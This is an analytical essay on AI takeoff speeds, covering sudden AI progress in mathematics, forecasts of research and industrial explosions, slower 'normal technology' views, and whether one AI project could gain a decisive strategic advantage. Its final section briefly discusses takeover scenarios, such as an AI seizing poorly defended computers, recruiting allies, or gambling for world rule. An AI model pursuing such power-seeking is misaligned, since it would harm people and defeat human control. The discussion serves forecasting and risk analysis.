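| Success at each step | Success at a 10-step task | Success at a 50-step task |
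|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 86% | 22% | 0.05% |
| 92% | 43% | 1.5% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |

Each row adds six percentage points to the reliability of a step, but success at the ten-step task roughly doubles each time. The 50-step task looks impossible until the last two rows. Progress that looked steady to a researcher who measured single steps would look like a sudden breakthrough to an employer who measured only finished jobs.

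If a computer catches every mistake and the AI gets one more try at each step, reliability per step rises from 80% to 96%, and success at the ten-step task rises from 11% to 66%. Areas where a computer can check the work may therefore improve suddenly and earlier than others.

Secrecy can also make smooth progress look like a jump. According to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of Astra found the solutions in August 2026, using tokens that would have cost customers about $2,000. OpenAI introduced the finished model only in September. Only staff can see the versions between releases. Christiano expected the size of the steps to depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release.

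### The breakthrough in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest recent case of apparently sudden progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* notes that high-school mathematics still challenged AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 AI was solving problems designed for top experts. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* lists later results. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In July, Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. Astra's ten solutions came in August. On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis.

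The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. In between, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison of leading models. OpenAI announced the 97.6% score, rounded to 98%, in *GPT-6 Astra*.

The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Of the roughly 50 problems in Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed seven. Even if all 19 had been impossible to answer correctly, leaving them out would raise the 5% score only to about 8%, and the 13% score to about 20%. The corrections therefore explain little of the rise.

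Few forecasters expected this result. In a May 2026 copy of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, a small prediction market, traders gave a score of 90% or more only a 4% chance. Most expected a score between 60% and 80%. Errors in the old version of the test may have lowered their estimates, although an updated test of similar difficulty would count under the market's rules.

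Progress on unsolved problems was even more abrupt. djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months (*Quantifying the mathocalypse*). That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Mathematics gained more than thirty years of progress in half a year, which is a moderate discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale.

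The number of solved problems can rise because people pay more attention to the problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website of Erdős's questions changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and some turned out to have been solved years earlier. But increased attention doesn't explain djbinder's list well, since its problems are the ones mathematicians discuss most.

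### Did ability jump, or only the results?

General measures of AI ability rose much less sharply. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, found that GPT-6 Astra gained six points over OpenAI's previous model on its Intelligence Index and only tied with Claude Fable 5.1. METR's analysis of Anthropic's scores found that progress had become about twice as fast, which is a steeper slope but not a leap. (OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster.)

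Smooth gains in ability could still produce sudden jumps in performance if many problems are about equally hard. Suppose the difficulty of a set of problems follows a bell curve, and an AI's ability rises by one standard deviation every few months. If it starts two standard deviations below the average difficulty, it will solve 2% of the problems at first, then 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. The score rises 14 points in the first and last steps, but 34 points in each of the two middle steps.

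This probably explains much of what happened in mathematics, together with the acceleration that METR measured. It is hard to be sure, because a general index averages many skills and could hide a jump in one of them. Each internal model's results on the same unsolved problems would be better evidence, but the companies haven't published them.

Both sides of the older debate can find support here. Weaker systems came first, as Christiano expected, and AI won olympiad medals and solved obscure problems before famous ones. Epoch AI predicted that AI would soon solve problems no person had solved. But the Riemann hypothesis came only 16 months after the olympiad gold. Yudkowsky had said that intermediate systems need not transform the economy, and they did not.

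### Will AI research follow mathematics?

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI research is next after math. Patel expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

Ord objects that he sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that they matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they may value a new concept more than a long list of proofs. AI companies mainly want whatever makes training cheaper or models more capable, whether or not anyone understands why it works.

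His example is the Transformer, which one AI researcher believes people could have invented two years earlier. Several groups had already recognised the value of attention, a technique that helps a network connect distant parts of a text. Patel thinks AI would be very good at finding such combinations.

Patel also accepts that AI's success in mathematics has leaned towards easily checked results such as counterexamples. He may be conceding too much, because in djbinder's data counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

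Experiments are slower and less reliable than proof checking, since a small experiment can make a bad training method look good. Suppose AI proposes 1,000 changes to a training method, and ten would help at full scale. If a small test passes all ten, but also passes 5% of the rest by mistake, about 60 changes survive and 50 of them are useless. The company then has to pay for larger experiments to find the ten that help.

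Patel's inference is therefore more convincing for automation than for the overall speed of progress. Research projects have many steps, so the share of projects AI can handle could rise suddenly even if its skills improve steadily. This may already be happening. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But METR found that public models still could not design a useful evaluation, a less clearly defined task than proving a theorem. A series of training methods that AI devised largely by itself and that still worked in full-size models would be stronger evidence that AI research is following mathematics.

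## How quickly would the physical economy change?

Mathematics and much of AI research happen on computers, so better AI can speed them up almost at once. A new battery or power station also needs materials, machinery, construction and often a permit, and these can still take a long time even while AI improves quickly. AI's capabilities and its effects on the physical world can therefore take off at different speeds.

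Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes measuring physical progress against the average rate at which scientists and engineers have improved technologies such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft over roughly the last 20 years. She supposes that AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of these scientists and engineers in mid-2028, and asks how many years of progress at the old rate their fields would then make in each calendar year. Christiano instead uses the time world output takes to double.

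People who expect a fast takeoff think physical technology will change little at first, while AI improves its own software until it is vastly superhuman. They expect AI to then create, within months, weeks or days, technologies that would have taken people centuries. In the slow-takeoff view, AI progress still speeds up further progress, but only once machines have taken over the physical work of making chips and everything chips depend on. The effects would be visible before AI could do all of science, and the world would become unrecognisable within years. Others expect no takeoff, and think AI will make research modestly faster or only keep it from stagnating.

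Cotra suspects that this disagreement explains much of why some people who expect human-level AI soon fear human extinction from AI and others don't. Someone who thinks such AI will add half a percentage point to economic growth has little reason to panic if they expect it in two years.

### Davidson's forecast of 2023

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was the first detailed quantitative model of takeoff. It estimates the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that using the AI would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. AI could therefore pass the 20% mark while hardly anyone was using it. Davidson valued that 20% of tasks at about $10 trillion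 a year, since labour earns about half of the world's $100 trillion output.

The model divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) the second AI takes to train than the first. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he found anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. The speed depends on how fast software improves, chips get cheaper and companies raise their spending on training. As AI automates more tasks, it speeds up research on software and chips and makes the economy richer, which pays for more research.

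| Version of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation with no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model with no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model with AI helping | 5 |
| Median when the inputs vary over their plausible ranges | 3 |

Davidson gave about a 15% chance that this would take less than one year and 60% that it would take less than five, even if progress were continuous. After allowing for jumps and other things the model leaves out, he raised the first figure to about 25%.

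These forecasts are from 2023, and expectations have changed a lot since. The model's median date for AI that can do all cognitive work was 2043, but the AI Futures Project's forecasters now think AI may be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In Davidson's framework, takeoff is faster if AI is easier to build, because the gap is smaller and companies can cross much of it just by spending more on training. His central assumption was that training human-level AI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 operations. If he had assumed 10^31, he would have given a 40% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 70% chance that it lasts less than three.

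The framework also leaves out training data and practice environments, which have since become central to progress through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. This training has made AI's abilities very uneven. AI has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, but METR found public models weaker at tasks that need judgement. This unevenness makes it hard to say whether AI has passed the 20% mark, and Davidson had warned that the share would be difficult to measure.

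He expected the economy to change more slowly than AI's abilities. If people kept AI under control, he guessed it would take about ten years to go from being actually used in 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. New technologies usually take decades to affect growth, workers would resist being replaced, and people would be wary of letting AI make important decisions. But the delay could end abruptly if a company reserved its best AI for research while that still brought large gains, then released vastly better systems all at once.

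### From better chips to robots that build robots

If software improvements ran out, AI could still speed up its own development through hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two ways this could happen.

In one possible feedback loop, AI does the research and design work for chips and chip-making machines. Existing factories adopt the new technology and produce better chips, which AI companies use to train more capable AI and run more copies of it. Those copies do the next round of chip research. In a second loop, robots also mine the materials, build the factories and run them. More factories make more chips, and the better AI trained on those chips designs better robots to build the next factories.

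| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold with energy captured on Earth |

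These figures are very rough, and the odds leave out regulation and war, but they suggest that the slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. Software research depends on new ideas, which get harder to find, whereas robots can multiply just by building copies of themselves. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, growth doesn't slow down, and any improvement in their design makes it accelerate. Scarce minerals could slow growth, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. The estimated chance of acceleration rises to 90% with all three loops running, because linked loops can accelerate together even when none of them could alone.

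The order of events could vary. Davidson and colleagues describe a gradual scenario in which software and chip research can't accelerate AI progress until robots contribute too. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast. In a bumpier scenario, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then slows while industry catches up. In the fastest scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chips and factories much more quickly.

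Fruit flies have been used to illustrate an upper limit on how fast the physical economy could grow. They develop from egg to adult in about a week and lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population with enough food could double roughly every day. Each new fly has a brain, which is a small computer, so the flies show that computing machinery can be copied very quickly. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and laboratory flies eat food that people prepare for them, whereas a self-copying chip industry would have to make its own materials.

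### An industrial explosion

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) bases an estimate on existing industry. He assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, and can therefore operate robots, but that there is no other new technology. He says current systems are not close to doing all that cognitive work.

Binder's data are the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, the entry for aluminium includes electricity and ore, and the entry for aircraft includes aluminium. Other tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder adds the robots and chips needed to replace human workers, then uses a method devised by John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow using only its own products.

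| Assumption | Time for physical output to double |
|---|---|
| The economy reinvests as much as possible | About one year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under two years |
| The economy reinvests half its output | 20 months |
| The economy burns no fossil fuels | Closer to two years |

Today's economy grows far more slowly because nobody would be available to staff extra factories. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would strengthen the incentive to invest. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces one $30-an-hour worker on each shift, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

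Growth in the first few years would be much slower than the table suggests, because the world has few autonomous robots and a limited supply of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's simulations, total economic output takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in another two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

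Binder argues that a few tasks only people can do would not hold growth back for long. If people had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This estimate is too optimistic if the remaining task requires rare skills. A shortage of technicians who can repair chip-making machines would slow the expansion long before then, however many former drivers and accountants were available.

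Robots may also take longer than Binder expects. Davidson and colleagues note that robotics has been a relatively slow area of AI, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They expect control to improve and costs to fall, and cite solar power as a precedent for the fall in costs. The price of solar power per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, a fall of about 27% with each doubling of capacity.

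Doubling times much shorter than a year would probably need new ways of making things. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss an industrial explosion in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human workers, and finally machines assemble products with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. Binder's yearly doubling is better supported, because it describes existing factories with robots replacing the staff.

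### A century of progress in a decade

Binder's economy grows by building more of the same things. MacAskill and Moorhouse are concerned with new technology, and argue that AI would probably bring a century's worth of it in less than ten years:

1. Human research effort grows about 4% a year.
2. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run it grows about 2.5-fold. The number of AI workers that companies can run therefore grows about 25-fold a year.
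3. They expect AI's total research effort to match that of people within two decades. From then on, the combined total grows at close to AI's rate.
4. Research has diminishing returns, so to fit a century of progress into a decade, total effort has to grow about 600-fold over that decade, which means nearly doubling every year.
5. Even if growth in AI's effort slowed to fivefold a year, it would come to about ten-million-fold over the decade.

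This calculation treats research as pure thought. To account for laboratories, equipment and experiments that take a fixed time, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of the growth they expect in their conservative case.

That correction may be the wrong kind if thought is a poor substitute for experiments, because then no multiple of research effort is enough, just as extra AI researchers may achieve little with a fixed number of chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human thought into choosing and analysing the most useful experiments. They add that companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and eventually staff them with robots.

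They also point out that the slowest fields don't set the average. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy parts of biology could supply a century of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still. This is a fair reply by their own measure, but it doesn't help much by Cotra's, which counts only physical technology. For example, mathematics could advance by a hundred years' worth of progress in a decade while battery research advanced by only fifteen.

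### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject fast takeoff and expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society slowly and under human control.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that a new AI method affects the economy only after several further steps, each with its own speed limit. Developers have to turn the method into a product, which is hard because a model that can do a task may not do it reliably. People then have to learn to use the product. Finally, organisations have to change how they work, and sometimes laws have to change too. In a talk based on the essay, Narayanan compares this last step to the electrification of factories. Owners who just replaced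 a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and the large gains came after they rearranged their factories around many small motors.

Slow adoption can also hold back capability. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed experience on real roads, and safety limited how fast they could get it.

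Narayanan gives radiology as an example of a job that was predicted to disappear but survived. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan says this does not seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at any identified skill, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

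Narayanan argues that superintelligence would not simply find a way around such obstacles, because most tasks aren't like chess, where the main human limitation is computing ability. Medical research is held back by gaps in knowledge that take experiments to fill. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which he co-wrote, adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a smarter model does not by itself shorten a five-year drug trial.

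The position has since become more open to rapid progress in AI itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

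They also criticise people who treat every bottleneck as permanent. If clinical trials delay new medicines, they ask whether simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. Their disagreement with MacAskill and Moorhouse is therefore partly about how quickly people would remove the obstacles once AI made this very profitable.

Binder argues that slow adoption can delay an industrial explosion but can't prevent one. He compares AI workers to skilled immigrants, who can start work without the employer redesigning its business, and expects places that restrict robots to lose out to places that allow them. The comparison works for AI that can take over a whole job, including the untidy parts. The electric motor is a better comparison for AI that does only some of the tasks, because someone still has to reorganise the rest of the work.

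### What businesses and scientists report

Large surveys show little effect so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, about nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

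They expected larger effects over the next three years, but not a takeoff. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. Economists' forecasts vary much more. Yotzov and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will add at most 0.66% to American productivity over ten years, and another that it could add 1.5 percentage points to productivity growth every year.

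A small average effect on workers can hide large effects on particular groups. One study estimates that AI has reduced the relative employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 by 16% in the occupations most exposed to it. Another finds that ChatGPT cut demand for freelance writing and translation by 20 to 50%, while demand for machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. A study of Danish workers, however, found almost no effect on pay or employment as of 2024.

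A second survey, of 734 executives, helps to explain the small effects. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow, with most firms mainly paying for subscriptions. Unlike in earlier waves of technology, the typical firm had bought little new equipment. They did find some productivity gains, which they think may take time to show up in revenue.

These results fit the normal-technology view, but they are weak evidence about what more capable AI would do. The larger survey ended before companies released the strongest models of 2026. It also covered existing firms, so it would miss new ones built around AI, which could avoid much of the reorganisation that slows older firms.

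A survey of scientists more directly supports the idea of a physical bottleneck. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. AI appears to be producing ideas faster than many laboratories can test them. A longer backlog doesn't in itself mean faster discovery, though it may still be useful if AI can pick out the best ideas.

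Meanwhile, AI's ability to do paid work on computers has risen quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about sixteen times as high. The model still fails on most projects, and a client who can't tell which ones will fail has to check them all.

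The data so far support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that businesses change slowly. But the freelance results suggest that their timescale of decades is too long for work that needs only a computer, because customers can buy a finished project without reorganising anything. The evidence on physical work is consistent with both views, since the explosion Binder describes would start only when AI can run robots well enough to replace most industrial workers.

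The start of a boom in the physical economy would be visible. Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods and might draw more people into factories for a while. So far the boom is much narrower. The supply of AI chips is growing fast, but the typical firm in Baslandze and colleagues' survey has bought little more than software.

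## Will one project pull ahead of the rest?

Bostrom, who coined the term "decisive strategic advantage", defined it in *Superintelligence* as a set of technological and other advantages large enough to "achieve complete world domination". According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, people who urge the United States to race its rivals to advanced AI rarely use the term, but their case depends on the premise that AI could give a superpower such an advantage.

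A project can be ahead for years without reaching that point. To get there, its lead has to last or grow, the project has to be able to turn that lead into power over everyone else, and whoever controls the project has to be willing to use that power.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path three months apart, and neither learns from the other. If capability grows by a constant factor each year, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays fixed at that factor to the power of 3/12. If growth is singular, with capability proportional to 1/(time remaining), the ratio is (t + 3)/t, where t is the number of months the leader has left.

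| Growth of capability | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | 1.8 times |
| 100-fold a year | 3.2 times |
| 1/(time remaining), leader has 6 months left | 1.5 times |
| 1/(time remaining), leader has 1 month left | 4 times |
| 1/(time remaining), leader has a tenth of a month left | 31 times |

In every row, the follower reaches the leader's current level exactly three months later. But under singular growth, the amount the leader gains in those three months keeps increasing. Ord gives this widening gap as one reason AI-driven research makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

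The gap stops widening if each pass around the feedback loop takes some minimum amount of time. In the earlier example where chip speed could double no faster than every three months, a project with a three-month lead stays one doubling ahead, however long the race goes on.

### Do improvements stay inside one project?

The arithmetic assumes that no ideas spread between projects, and Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether that is realistic. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction of "a fast, local increase in capability", and Hanson objected mainly to "local". In 2011 they debated on stage whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming or industry did of theirs. Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes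 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving each other. The company keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

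The closest real case Hanson knew of was Engelbart's set of tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have saved it. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

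Hanson also listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between competitors. A winner pulls further ahead if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. Competitors stay closer if information leaks, if they share technical standards, or if they buy from each other. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival, but early farmers and industrialists did not. Hanson attributes the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases.

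Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. He considered the most important factor to be how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement, which he thinks explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. He also pointed out that some resources can't be shared. Many projects can use the same good design, but an AI that seizes poorly defended computers can then defend them against other AIs.

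Hanson argued in an earlier mailing-list exchange, *Two draft papers*, that for a local takeoff to happen, sharing knowledge inside the project would have to be enormously easier than sharing it with outsiders. Ideas already move far more easily within one person's head than between people, yet most innovation comes from ideas that many people share, because one person innovates so slowly compared with the whole economy.

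This is a good argument about a single mind, but a leading AI company could run millions of copies of its best model. Those copies might share results with each other in seconds and keep them from competitors, so the company would have a research community of its own. Whether that community could rival everyone else's depends on the company's share of the world's computing power.

Today's companies behave partly as each man expected. They sell access to their models, which spreads the benefits. Competitors can also train on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation. But the companies guard their methods, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

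### Can a lead survive a gradual takeoff?

Christiano described the future as the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted this description but still gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

He argues from military history. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had a roughly 90% chance of beating the whole world of around 1910. He concluded that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the last 300 years. If progress were 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be enough, and if it were 100 times as fast, a lead of about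 four months would be.

No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to stop its technology from leaving, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thinks a company can keep its technology from leaking much more easily than a whole economy can, and that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research would. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States.

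In his main example, the leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months, which he says would be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But at 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, six months would be like 5 to 50 years. Most of that range falls short of the 30 years his argument needs.

He found a more serious mistake himself, and in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) he withdrew a key step in his argument. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that nobody else has, and its rival gains access to ten new ideas a month, which puts the rival three months behind. If research then speeds up tenfold and the rival gains 100 ideas a month, the same 30 ideas amount to a lead of nine days, and the leader would need 300 to stay three months ahead.

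Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the distance between the cars grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows a little, but the gap in time shrinks a lot.

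A commenter asks whether the ability to dominate depends on ideas rather than time. If it does, a shrinking lead in time doesn't in itself hurt the leader, because the lead it needs shrinks too. But the leader is no closer to winning either. It started with three months' worth of secret ideas at the old pace, and it needs 30 years' worth. Only a project that does a large share of the research itself, and keeps the results to itself, could build up that much. Kokotajlo thinks 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough if one company had that share at the start of a several-year takeoff.

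A project that keeps its innovations secret also gives up the income from selling them, and in a fast-growing economy it could soon be poorer than rivals that sell and reinvest. A company can reduce this loss by selling the use of a model without revealing how it works. A government could avoid it by taxing the rest of the economy to fund a secret project.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* adds that followers can catch up if copying a successful project is easier than discovering how to improve AI. High fixed costs would keep new competitors out, and a leader might buy or destroy the remaining ones. In this account, a faster takeoff helps the leader because AI research would speed up more than the human institutions rivals rely on to respond.

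### From a technological lead to power

A lead in AI must produce some other advantage before it can decide a conflict. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the Gulf War to argue that this could happen. The American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones, thanks to better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft. The essay suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

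The comparison with Iraq supports a narrower conclusion than world domination, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and faced a large coalition. A nuclear power could deter an attacker with much better tanks unless the attacker could also destroy or disable its missiles. A lead in AI would have to provide that ability to make world domination possible.

Commenters on the reading guide *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) discuss Cortés and Pizarro, who each set out with a few hundred men and conquered an empire of millions. Technology was only part of their advantage, because they also had local allies and brought diseases to which the population had no immunity. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could find local allies too, for example by advising one side in a war.

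A company would start with far fewer resources than a country. One with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to match a tenth of world output. Christiano notes in the same discussion that a thousandfold gain would still leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He expects governments to confiscate a dominant company's assets long before the company could seize anyone else's. As an exception, he says a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world and few people had expected it.

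Christiano does accept that a major country could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo replies that a company need not fight its government, because it could gain control of the government through lobbying and activism, both of which AI would make far more effective. He adds that small groups have often taken over large institutions.

Forethought has asked whether a country could also come to dominate without a war, by outgrowing the rest of the world. Suppose a country produces a quarter of world output and begins doubling its economy every year, as in Binder's industrial explosion, three years before anyone else. If output elsewhere barely changes in that time, the country's share rises from 25% to 73%. Once the others begin doubling yearly too, its share stays at 73%. A three-month head start would raise its share only to 28%. The leader would gain more if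 growth kept accelerating, and less if it had to import raw materials from countries that demanded robots in return.

Rivals could also combine against a leader. Kokotajlo doubts that they would succeed, because AI progress depends heavily on a few talented people working closely together, and such teams are harder to pool than trade. He adds that a coalition strong enough to win would in effect be a single project. Bostrom favours international collaboration on superintelligence, and one form he discusses is a highly secretive joint project. In *Superintelligence 28*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that such a project makes less sense if building AI is a long series of small steps.

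Finally, the holder of a decisive advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world. The example is imperfect because the United States may not have been able to do so. One commenter under *Superintelligence 7* thinks an early attack on Soviet cities could have succeeded. Another replies that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and could have survived losing a few cities.

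A third commenter cites Bostrom's point that a government offered a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction would probably decline, while an AI with no aversion to risk might accept if it valued the prize highly enough. Kokotajlo thinks people who controlled the leading AI might hold back, or use their position to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects, but he worries that an AI with other goals would take over.

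### How large are the leads now?

The easiest lead to measure is the one that closed models have over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score and finds the first day a public closed model matched it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar estimates, including one for cybersecurity by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made its own cybersecurity estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

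| What the estimate covers | Date | How far behind open models are |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

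The best open model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap has grown by a day each day since because no better open model has appeared. The gap measured on any one day therefore depends on when the last release happened.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared in July, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3, but by Raschka's measure that model was still 95 days behind. In April, the US government's testing centre had estimated a much larger gap of eight months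 for a DeepSeek model, though the two figures come from different tests.

Chinese developers are much further behind in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If both totals grew 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent growth rate of new capacity, China would need just over two years to reach the present American total. When a country trains a model, good algorithms and distillation can make up for some of the shortage. This would be harder when AI does the research, because the number of AI researchers a country can run depends on its supply of chips.

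None of the top closed developers had a clear public lead this autumn. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record in November.

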